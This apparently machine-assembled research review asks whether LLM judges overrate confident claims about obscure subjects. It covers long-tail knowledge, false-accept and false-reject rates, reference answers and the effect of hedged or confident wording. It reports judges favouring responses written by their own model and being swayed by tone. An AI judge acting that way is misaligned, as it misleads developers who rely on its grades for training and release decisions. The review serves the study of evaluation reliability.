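# Do LLM judges overrate confident claims about obscure subjects?

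## What do automated judges do, and what is the long tail of knowledge?

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that grades the output of a language model. LLM judges are faster and cheaper than human graders, so they now do much of the grading that people used to do. Their grades have two main uses. Developers and researchers report them as benchmark scores, and Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) note in *Balanced Accuracy* that such measurements feed directly into decisions about which models to release. Developers also use the grades as rewards in training, so that a model learns to produce more of what its judge grades highly.

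LLM judges may accept a well-worded claim without support more readily than a person would when the claim concerns a minor historical figure, a specialist field or a language with little written text. Support here means evidence that the claim is true. A grader who cannot recall the facts has little left to go on except the wording. That is a reason to expect the mistake, but whether judges make it has to be measured, and the most common way of checking a judge can miss it entirely.

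### What a judge receives and returns

A judge receives a prompt containing instructions, a question and at least one answer, and sometimes a rubric (a list of grading criteria) or a source text. It returns a score, a label, a ranking or a written assessment (*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, 2026). A typical template, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), describes the judge as an expert evaluator and requires step-by-step reasoning followed by a single rating from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". Because one number covers all three qualities, a judge can follow the instructions and still give a decent mark to a false answer that is clear and sounds helpful.

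The term "LLM-as-a-judge" goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which distinguished grading a single answer from picking the better of two. A judge that compares two answers can correctly prefer the better one even when both are false, so its verdict doesn't show whether either is true. The cleanest evidence on unsupported claims therefore comes from judges that mark one answer at a time as correct or incorrect.

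It matters even more whether the judge sees a reference answer, meaning one known or assumed to be correct. Without a reference, the judge sees only the question and the answer, so it has to decide whether the claim is true. With one, it only has to decide whether two pieces of text agree. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, ten mathematics questions with a pair of answers to each, and showed it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. That fell to 6 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 3 when it included a reference answer. Twenty trials on an outdated model are weak evidence about current error rates. But they do show that the answers GPT-4 was grading could mislead it, even on at least one problem it could solve when asked separately.

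Grading short factual answers is close to mechanical when the grader has a reference answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) compared graders built on Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, both of which were given the correct answer, and found that they agreed 98.2% of the time. But a reference exists only where somebody has already found the answer, which is least likely for obscure subjects.

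### The long tail and how to measure it

Some facts appear in a model's training text many thousands of times, but most hardly appear at all. A graph of facts sorted by frequency has a tall head and a very long tail, so the rare facts are called "the long tail of knowledge". Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, count domain-specific, cultural and time-bound knowledge as part of the long-tail problem, alongside low frequency. "Obscure" therefore covers several things, and researchers measure them differently.

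Wikipedia page views are the easiest measure of a subject's obscurity to obtain. Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used them to build PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions. They sampled facts from Wikidata, a free database that stores facts as triples (subject, relationship, object), turned each triple into a question with a template, and recorded the monthly page views of its subject. Anyone can look up page views, even when a model's training text is secret. But page views measure how many people read about a subject, which only approximates how much text about it a model saw.

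Counting documents in the training data is more direct. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counts the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. Doing this for 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. The counts are still rough. Of 300 documents that the researchers checked by hand, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler method, counting entity names and their aliases in the training text of OLMo, a model whose developers publish their data.

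These measures do not always identify the same subjects as rare. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared page views, frequency in Wikipedia text and the number of links to an entity in a graph of facts, and warned against treating them as interchangeable. "Rare" is also relative to the sample. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), three recent models recognised nearly all the public figures they were shown, including those in the bottom third by page views, so a study that used that bottom third as its "obscure" group would not be testing obscurity.

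*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) provides the usual measure of how much data a language has. It sorted languages into six classes, using the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and, for unlabelled text, the number of Wikipedia pages. Class 5 held seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 2, with a small set of labelled data, included Zulu, Lao and Irish. Class 0 held 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, with virtually no data of either kind. A resource class describes the language of a question, not how widely known the answer is. For example, a question in Zulu about the capital of France asks for a very widely known fact in a language with little data.

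### Why frequency predicts recall

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights without looking anything up. A reference-free judge that cannot search can check a claim only against this knowledge, and judges are best at grading questions they can answer themselves.

Mallen and colleagues guessed that models memorise what the web discusses often. On PopQA, accuracy rose with the subject's page views for almost every type of relationship. On the 4,000 least popular questions, three models of very different sizes, up to a version of GPT-3, scored between 15% and 19%. Increasing model size helped mainly with popular subjects.

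Kandpal and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that this correlation arises simply because questions about rare things are harder. First, on one of their question sets, people who could read the relevant background text did best on the rarest facts, the opposite of the models' trend. Second, they trained a model, then trained it again without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that appearing often in the training data makes a fact easier for a model to recall.

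A recent study puts a formula on the relationship. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from fields with millions of publications down to topics with fewer than fifty, and checked whether the references were real. For 16 of the models they fitted

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters in the model, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation. The proposed mechanism is interference. A model stores more facts than it has separate dimensions to store them in, so the facts overlap, and recalling one brings up noise from the rest. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has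 less noise. The authors are careful to say that their data fit this story without singling it out.

Current models still have a long-tail problem, but it now lies more in recalling facts than in storing them. Calderon and colleagues separated facts that a model has stored from facts it can produce on demand. To test storage, they gave the model a Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the fact. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages, against 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Of the stored facts, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Letting the model reason first cut that gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Even the rare facts came from Wikipedia, so these figures probably overstate how well models know more obscure subjects.

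A judge's failure to recall something would be fairly harmless if the judge always detected it, but models do not always do so. In *When the Text Is Silent*, two of the three models claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14–20% of names the researchers had made up.

### Two kinds of error, and why agreement hides them

A judge that marks answers correct or incorrect has two error rates. The false-accept rate (FAR) is the share of wrong answers it marks correct, and the false-reject rate (FRR) is the share of right answers it marks wrong. The two can differ widely in the same judge. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about faulty student programs and found that they recognised more than 96% of valid outputs (an FRR below 4%) but fewer than 25% of invalid ones (an FAR above 75%).

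Many studies instead report agreement, the percentage of answers on which judge and human give the same verdict. Agreement counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections alike, so it doesn't show whether a judge scores too high or too low. If 60 of 100 answers are right, a judge whose only errors are seven wrong acceptances gives a score of 67%, while one whose only errors are seven wrong rejections gives 53%. Both agree with the truth 93% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found that judges with over 90% agreement with humans could still be more than 10 points away from the human score, even though these judges had reference answers.

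Kappa is a common refinement. It corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Cohen's version compares two graders and Fleiss' version several. But kappa has no direction either: the two judges above get 0.85 and 0.86. It also moves with the mix of answers, as Collot and colleagues point out. A judge with an FAR of 10% and an FRR of 5% has a kappa of 0.85 when 60% of answers are right and about 0.45 when only 5% are. A low kappa on an obscure subject may reflect nothing worse than a lot of wrong answers.

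To recover the direction, let a be the true share of correct answers. The judge marks as correct most of the right answers, a × (1 − FRR), plus some of the wrong ones, (1 − a) × FAR. Subtract a, and the judge overstates accuracy by

(1 − a) × FAR − a × FRR

This is the formula from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), rewritten in terms of error rates. When the result is negative, the judge understates accuracy. In the paper's example, with an FAR of 30% and an FRR of 10%, the judge overstates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for any model above that.

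Here is an invented example, with nine familiar claims for every obscure one in the bottom row.

| Invented example | True share correct | FAR | FRR | Judge's score | Overstated by | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar claims | 60% | 10% | 5% | 61% | 1 point | 93% | 0.85 |
| Obscure claims | 30% | 40% | 5% | 56.5% | 26.5 points | 70.5% | 0.44 |
| Pooled, nine to one | 57% | 14.9% | 5% | 60.6% | 3.6 points | about 91% | 0.81 |

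On obscure claims, this judge gives the model nearly twice its true score. A researcher who looked only at the pooled row would see 91% agreement and might reasonably call the judge reliable.

**A judge can inflate scores more on obscure subjects even if its FAR is no higher there.** If the FAR on obscure claims were 10%, as it is on familiar ones, the judge would still overstate accuracy by 5.5 points on obscure claims, compared with 1 point on familiar ones, because more of the obscure answers are wrong and can be accepted by mistake. In the example, the larger number of wrong answers accounts for 5.5 of the 26.5 points, and the higher FAR accounts for the other 21. Only those 21 points bear on whether obscurity makes judges more likely to accept a wrong answer.

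Researchers who have human labels for some of the answers can estimate both error rates and work backwards, since

a = (judge's score − FAR) / (1 − FAR − FRR)

For the obscure claims, this gives (0.565 − 0.40) / 0.55, which is the correct 30%. If the researchers had instead reused error rates estimated on familiar claims, they would get about 55% and believe they had fixed the problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how far a judge's quality can shift between subjects. The measure of quality is the denominator of that formula, 1 − FAR − FRR, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. One judge scored 0.64 and 0.67 on two models' mathematics answers, but 0.18 and 0.53 on the same models' biology answers.

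### What a decisive study would need

To settle whether judges overrate confident claims about obscure subjects, researchers would have to give the same claims to judges and to people, and know independently which claims are true. They would vary the rarity of the subject and the confidence of the wording separately, so that each true and each false claim appears in both a confident and a plain version, for common and for rare subjects alike. The first number to look at would be

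(judge FAR on rare − judge FAR on common) − (human FAR on rare − human FAR on common)

A positive value means that obscurity raises false acceptance more in judges than in people. The researchers would then check whether confident wording widens the gap. They would also need the FRR, because a grader can reach a low FAR by rejecting everything.

The easiest requirement to overlook is that truth be established independently. Lee and colleagues treat the human verdict as the truth, which is sensible when the aim is to predict what humans would say. But in a comparison between judges and humans, the judges could never outscore the humans, because the human verdict would always count as correct. Rarity and wording need to be varied separately because they may be correlated in ordinary model output, and difficulty may be correlated with them. For example, Kandpal and colleagues suspected that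 questions about rare entities are more often simple.

The answer also depends on which humans the judge is compared with. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) defines human ratings relative to a population of raters, which might be all users in a region or a set of licensed radiologists. For obscure claims, the choice of population could easily reverse the result. Specialists may know that a claim is false. Lay people who cannot look anything up are much like a reference-free judge, and good prose may mislead them just as often. People who can search are able to check directly whether a claim is supported, and the annotators who did best on the rarest facts had the relevant Wikipedia text. If a judge without search does worse than people with it, access to search may explain the whole gap. That comparison is still useful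 to someone deciding whether to replace human fact-checkers with a judge that cannot search, but a claim that judges are more gullible than people requires both to have the same access to evidence.

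## Can a judge grade an answer to a question it cannot answer itself?

A judge usually cannot grade an answer to a question it cannot answer itself, unless someone supplies the correct answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) recorded which questions each judge could answer and how well it graded responses to them. On questions a judge had got wrong, its verdicts agreed only weakly with those of human experts, and sometimes no better than chance. When the judge was given a correct reference answer, most of the agreement came back.

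### Grading finance questions with and without the answer

Analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 questions with worked answers, arranged as 80 two-part conversations. One conversation is about how a two-year telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts. Each question took about an hour to write, clean and verify.

The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. MT-Bench comes with reference answers by GPT-4, and 15 of these 40 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. One of them gives the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero instead of 3, because GPT-4 dropped a minus sign. A judge that relies on this reference will mark correct answers wrong.

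Six models, from the small Gemma 2 2B up to GPT-4o, each answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response. They had the corrected reference answer, could look things up but not with a chatbot, and failed a response if any part of it was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then acted as judges, with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human one. In one task the judge marked a single response as correct or incorrect. In the other it saw two responses, exactly one of them correct, and had to pick that one. It saw each pair in both orders, and a judge that changed its choice scored a tie. These are the kappas for the pairs:

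| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own answer | Could answer: human reference | Could not: no reference | Could not: own answer | Could not: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
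| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

When GPT-4o graded with its own answer as the reference, it scored 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it could not. The second score is lower than the 0.30 it got with no reference, presumably because it was grading against a wrong answer. Making a judge commit to its own answer first therefore helped only on pairs where it already knew the answer.

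The questions a judge gets wrong are also harder, but the last column of the table is good evidence that the drop isn't simply because responses to them are harder to grade. GPT-4o goes from 0.30 to 0.83 on the same questions and responses when it is also given the right answer. The mix of right and wrong answers can't explain the drop either, since every pair contained one of each.

Grading single responses is closer to this report's question, because the judge assesses one claim at a time. On questions that the judge could not answer, kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 without a reference and from 0.56 to 0.81 with a human reference. The estimates are noisy (GPT-4o's 0.16 has a margin of ±0.14), but the gap is much larger than the noise. A correct reference also helped more than a bigger model did. Over all single responses, the small Qwen judge scored 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o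 scored 0.47 without them.

A wrong reference can make judges grade worse than they would with no reference. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges together scored 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with the human one, and only 0.21 with a version that the researchers had edited to be wrong. The judges mostly followed the wrong reference and failed correct responses. GPT-4o occasionally noticed the error and overruled the reference, as it did when one swapped the definitions of two kinds of retirement product. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) likewise found that grading becomes unreliable when the reference contradicts the judge's parametric knowledge.

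The study has an important limitation as a comparison with people. The human graders had the human reference and were told to treat it as correct, so only judges given that reference were working from the same answer key. An analyst with no key and no search engine might have done just as badly on the hardest questions as a judge without the reference. The experiment therefore shows how much judges depend on knowing the answer, but not whether people depend on it less.

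### The same dependence in a newer model

The judges in that study date from about 2024, but a much newer model shows the same dependence. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices or the number of papers that meet some condition. They computed the true answers from a database of 45,441 device records, so these did not depend on a human grader's opinion. Six systems built on the model Qwen3-14B produced 4,530 answers, and only 20.4% were right.

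Claude Opus 5.5 graded these answers almost perfectly when the prompt included the computed answer, with a kappa of 0.98. Without the computed answer, kappa was 0.56. On questions that compare two materials or describe a trend over several years, kappa was at most 0.09, practically chance level.

A judge's ignorance hardly matters when it is given the answer. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that models with a reference graded accurately even when they had failed to answer correctly themselves. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found the same pattern in exam marking. With a rubric, small, cheap judges gave the same scores as expensive ones, and nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer. Without the rubric, in the paper's phrase, "grading turns back into answering", and the judges' scores rose and diverged.

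### Which way do judges err when they do not know?

These kappas do not show whether a judge that lacks the answer tends to accept a response or to reject it.

Thakur and colleagues proposed a simple model that separates the two. Suppose a judge applies the grading standard properly with probability P_c. The rest of the time it tosses a weighted coin, which comes up "correct" with probability P₊ whether or not the answer is right. In terms of error rates, that means

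FAR = (1 − P_c) × P₊

FRR = (1 − P_c) × (1 − P₊)

Adding the two lines gives P_c = 1 − FAR − FRR, the measure of judge quality that Fiedler used. Dividing the first line by the sum gives P₊ = FAR / (FAR + FRR). A judge that is guessing marks answers "correct" more often than "incorrect" if P₊ is above 0.5, and less often if it is below 0.5.

Eleven language models graded answers to 400 trivia questions, and ten of them had a P₊ well above 0.5. GPT-4 Turbo's was 0.69, Llama-3 70B's was 0.90 and Llama-2 70B's was 0.99. Llama-2 70B accepted many answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure". JudgeLM, which was trained specifically for grading, was the exception, with a P₊ of 0.19. That value is hard to believe, because JudgeLM gave eight of the nine models higher scores than the human graders did in the same paper's table of scores.

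These judges had reference answers, so their leniency when in doubt doesn't show that they say "correct" when they don't know the facts. The uncertainty was about whether an answer matched the reference. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B caught more than 96% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% and 23%, respectively, of underspecified answers. For example, the study's rules count "Edward" as wrong in place of "Edward VI" in an answer about the five Tudor monarchs. At least part of the measured leniency therefore comes from a looser marking standard rather than from accepting false claims.

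A judge that defaults to "correct" does not always score answers higher than humans do. GPT-4 Turbo's values imply an FAR of about 9% and an FRR of about 4%, but because roughly 70% of the answers were right, its average score was about a point below the human one.

Other judges with references have clearly been too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge given the official answers graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. It wrongly rejected answers in 10.8% of all cases and wrongly accepted them in 0.9%, for an FRR of 15% and an FAR of about 3%. The answers it wrongly rejected were typically true but underspecified, and the human raters had accepted them. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a judge with reference answers disagreed with checked labels 14 times, and in 13 of those cases it had rejected a right answer. So vague answers can lead to wrong rejections or wrong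 acceptances, depending on how strictly the humans grade them.

To learn what judges do when they are unsure of the *facts*, we have to remove the reference answer. Han and colleagues did this with three judges. The P₊ column below shows the results of applying the coin-toss model to the judges' error rates.

| Judge | Reference answer | FAR | FRR | P₊ | Judge's score (truth: 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
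| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.04 | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.27 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.38 | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.53 | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.70 | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.72 | 62.1% |

Without the reference answer, every judge accepted more wrong answers and rejected more right ones. The smallest judge leaned towards "correct", the middle one was about equally likely to give either verdict, and Claude leaned towards "incorrect", rejecting almost a third of the right answers. Claude still scored the systems too high overall, because four in five answers were wrong and it accepted more of those than it rejected right ones.

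One of the six systems had no documents or database to consult and answered from memory. It was right 4.2% of the time, the worst of the six. Without a reference, both small Qwen judges ranked it first, and they accepted 67.9% and 91.3% of its wrong answers. Some of this may be favouritism, since Qwen3-14B had written all the answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accept their own responses more often than other models' responses, and that the difference is largest when they have no reference or only their own answer.

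Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, also found that judges gave too much credit to wrong answers when they had no reference answer, across three languages. They first tested how much each judge knew about the task it was grading. Then they added a reference answer to the prompt, varied its position, and counted how many verdicts changed. Adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts, but that is the maximum over all the settings, and the typical share may be much lower. People also graded a subset of the answers, and the changes generally brought the judges closer to the human verdicts.

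The results may vary partly because a judge can lack the correct answer in two ways. It may have no answer at all, in which case its default determines the grade. Or it may have a wrong answer, in which case it will tend to accept responses that share its mistake and reject the correct one, whatever its default is. Krumdick and colleagues split questions by whether the judge answered them correctly, which puts both cases in the same group. It would be useful to know which case is more common for obscure facts, because a judge that shares the answering model's mistakes is a worse problem than one that guesses.

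### How generous are judges to begin with?

If judges overrate answers in general, then finding that they overrate answers about obscure subjects does not show that obscurity is the cause. Testing whether obscurity matters first requires knowing how much judges overrate answers in general.

Ratings without a reference tend to bunch near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) took 5,000 prompts from a training dataset, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. Twelve judges rated each response separately, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. On the 10-point scale, the preferred responses often scored above 8, but with some judges the rejected ones still averaged between 7 and 8. Ties were very common. On the 5-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the response GPT-4 preferred higher than the other 50.1% of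 the time and at least as high 92.6% of the time, so it gave both the same score in over 40% of cases.

The ratings were also unstable. The researchers collected ten ratings of each response, and even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time. When nearly all the scores fall within two or three points of each other, that much variation can easily hide a real difference in quality.

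These high marks are not necessarily errors, though. A rejected response lost to a better one, but it may still be good and entirely true. The bunching does show that a reference-free rating has little room to separate a sound answer from a slightly worse one. This dataset can't settle whether false answers get the same high marks.

Search engine evaluation offers a firmer comparison with people. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, asked four small open models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, whether passages were relevant to search queries, and compared the results with human labels from two years of a standard evaluation. With yes-or-no labels, the models rated 19–45% of passages higher than the humans did and only 2–11% lower. On a four-level scale they rated 45–67% too high. Most of these errors were mild. A model would call an irrelevant passage somewhat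 relevant, and rarely gave it the top label. (The direction is partly a matter of room, as a passage already on the bottom level can't be underrated.)

In the yes-or-no task, every model assigned its chosen label an average probability of over 95%, whether its verdict was right or wrong. The models' confidence was therefore little help in finding their mistakes.

The same models did better when they compared two passages. When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it was right 85–93% of the time, but on 24–45% of pairs its choice changed with the order. The models seldom chose the worse passage in both orders. More often they did not distinguish between the two, and a judge that cannot distinguish between two passages will give both a good mark when it grades them separately.

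Relevance assessment is a useful baseline because it requires little knowledge. The query and the passage are both in the prompt, and the judge doesn't have to know whether the passage is true. The four models still overrated relevance, so some leniency doesn't come from missing facts. A study of obscure claims therefore has to show that the same judge is more lenient on them than on familiar ones. Each judge needs its own baseline, because these four models are small and Claude's results on solar cells suggest that a stronger judge can have the opposite tendency.

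### When is checking easier than answering?

One objection is that a judge shouldn't need to be able to answer a question to grade it, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, it takes some work to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but only one multiplication to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

For some tasks, a judge can grade an answer it could not have produced. It can check whether each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones without being able to come up with the proof. It can also test code and grade it by how the program behaves. Girrbach and colleagues note that models trained to verify answers have done well in mathematics and programming. In both fields, either the answer contains what the judge needs to check it, or a mechanical procedure can check it.

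Judges without references did badly on the finance questions they couldn't answer, even though many of the finance questions have worked calculations that a judge can follow line by line. The telephone lease suggests why. The relevant accounting standard lets the company spread the payments over the two years as an expense, because telephones count as low-value items. A response that applies some other rule can be wrong even if its arithmetic is flawless, and a judge that doesn't know which rule applies can't catch the mistake by following the steps. Even a judge that can check an answer may not check it properly, as GPT-4's errors on Zheng and colleagues' mathematics questions showed.

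In the solar cell study, Claude accepted fewer wrong answers when it could see the working, and fewer still when it was given the correct answer. One of the six systems tested answered by writing queries to the database of devices. Its answers were the hardest to grade without help, with Claude accepting 46.6% of the wrong ones, compared with 6–11% of the wrong answers from systems that searched text. When Han and colleagues also showed Claude the queries and their results, it accepted 26.0% and could spot specific faults, such as a query that calculated a mean instead of the requested median. With the computed answer in the prompt, it accepted 0.8%.

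Evidence helps a judge only if it can settle the question. Eight passages from the literature can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers, and giving Claude up to eight barely changed its performance. Its false acceptance rate (FAR) fell from 11.1% to 8.9%, while its false rejection rate (FRR) rose from 30.7% to 33.2%.

A judge can check a bare fact about an obscure person only by already knowing it or looking it up, because there are no steps to follow and nothing to run. If a model asserts that a little-known nineteenth-century botanist was born in Olomouc, the judge can check that Olomouc is a town, that it existed at the time, and that it suits the botanist's surname and career. Those checks will catch a careless error, but Brno or any of a dozen other towns would pass them too. A model that doesn't know the birthplace will usually guess one that fits, so its guess will pass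 the same checks as the correct answer.

For facts, a better version of the objection is that recognising an answer may be easier than recalling it. Many people who couldn't name the capital of Burkina Faso would recognise "Ouagadougou". Calderon and colleagues found that models have stored many rare facts that they can't produce on demand, so a judge might likewise recognise the right answer when shown it. The finance results don't rule this out. GPT-4o's kappa on pairs it couldn't answer was 0.30 rather than zero, so it still had some ability to pick the right response when shown both, although it may also have been spotting flaws in the wrong one.

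But recognition can help a judge only with facts that appeared in its training data, even if they appeared just a handful of times. The judge also has to distinguish recognizing an answer from finding it plausible. *When the Text Is Silent* used invented names to show that models sometimes fail to do this.

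## Do judges reward confident and fluent wording more than people do?

Both people and LLM judges may go by how a claim sounds when they can't check it. Judges probably do this more than people when an answer is hedged, but there is much less sign of it when an answer is confident. In the most direct comparison, several judges rejected correct answers for containing phrases like "I'm not sure", while people with the same answer key barely reacted to such phrases. Adding "certainly" to a false answer rarely makes a judge accept it, whereas people who don't check the facts accept many errors that are stated assertively.

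"Well-worded" can mean at least three things. Stated confidence is how sure the writer claims to be. Fluency is how natural the text is, which researchers usually measure by how well a language model predicts it. Polish covers length, formatting and citations. An answer can have one of these without the others. For example, "Possibly Brno" is fluent but unsure, and a page of headings and footnotes can be awkward to read.

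### Stated confidence

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) changed only the epistemic markers in an answer, the phrases that state how sure the speaker is. Its test set, EMBER, starts from 2,000 answers by GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing to general-knowledge questions, which people had already graded right or wrong. GPT-4o wrote two more versions of each answer, one with a strengthener ("I am confident that") and one with a weakener ("I'm not sure, but"). It used the 20 strengtheners and 20 weakeners that language models use most, and human annotators corrected the results. Five LLM judges then graded every version with a reference answer in the prompt. All three versions of an answer deserved the same grade because they stated the same facts.

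These are the error rates on GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong:

| Judge | FAR: plain | FAR: strengthener | FAR: weakener | FRR: plain | FRR: strengthener | FRR: weakener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% | 5.0% | 9.9% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.7% | 8.9% | 10.2% | 17.4% | 22.1% | 22.6% |
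| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% | 7.3% | 8.8% | 26.3% |

Four of the five judges accepted fewer wrong answers with a strengthener than without one, and GPT-4 Turbo's acceptance rate barely changed. Weakeners had a much bigger effect, mainly on correct answers. GPT-4o's rejection rate for correct answers rose from 7% to 26%, and Llama 3 8B rejected more than half. Some of those rejections are defensible because one of the weakeners was "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a strict marker could call a refusal to answer.

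EMBER also contains 823 pairs of one right and one wrong response to an instruction. Llama 3 8B picked the right one 77.0% of the time when both were worded plainly. When the right response was hedged, that fell to 52.2% if the wrong one was emphatic and to 46.8% if the wrong one was plain. So with a hedged right response, the model picked the wrong one more often when it was plain than when it was emphatic. GPT-4o showed the same order with much smaller drops (93.3%, 90.3% and 88.3%).

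Adding expressions of uncertainty to one model's responses can reverse a judge's ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o won 58.6% of its comparisons with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers added these expressions to GPT-4o's responses only, it won 22.8%.

Nine people graded 100 of the question-answering items for the human comparison, three people to each version, with the reference answer in front of them. They were 87.3% accurate on plain answers, 87.3% on answers with strengtheners and 87.0% on answers with weakeners. Each version received 300 verdicts, so the 0.3-point gap is a difference of one verdict.

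This sample is so small that the test could easily have missed a real difference of about five points. GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell by about ten points when the answers contained weakeners, so people are probably steadier than GPT-4o. But Llama 3 70B lost only about one point and GPT-4 Turbo hardly changed, and a test of this size can't separate people from judges like those. We can learn even less from it about accepting false claims, because only about 15 of the 100 answers would have been wrong.

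Newer judges seem hard to mislead by tone alone, at least on well-known material. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 500 pairs of answers based on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. A language model rewrote each wrong answer to sound definite and each right one to sound unsure. Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Nobody tested the judges on the unaltered answers or gave the pairs to people, so we don't know how much the rewording lowered accuracy or whether people would have done better. The judges probably also knew most of the answers.

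Assertive phrasing can still have some effect, depending on the prompt. When *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidates more assertive, the judges' verdicts shifted by 4–11 percentage points with an ordinary prompt, at most 2 points with one alternative way of prompting, and 8–14 points with another.

Peer review is a harder test, since a reviewer has no answer key and the claims are new. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in a more confident and a less confident style, and told it to leave the scientific content alone. Six models reviewed the versions separately, and all six tended to score the confident one higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the less confident version higher for 6%. It would have accepted 21.0%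 of the papers only in their confident version, and 2.8% only in their less confident one. GPT-5.5 gave both versions of most papers the same score, but scored the confident version higher for 20% and the less confident version higher for 8%.

Again, most of the effect came from hedges. All six models scored the hedged versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. However, the hedged versions changed the wording more. Hedges rose from 1.5 to 13.6 per thousand words, while words like "clearly" rose only from 1.9 to 3.2 in the confident versions. A follow-up edited individual phrases in both styles. Adding hedges to confident papers made all three models tested give lower scores, while removing emphatic words had a smaller effect that was significant only for Claude.

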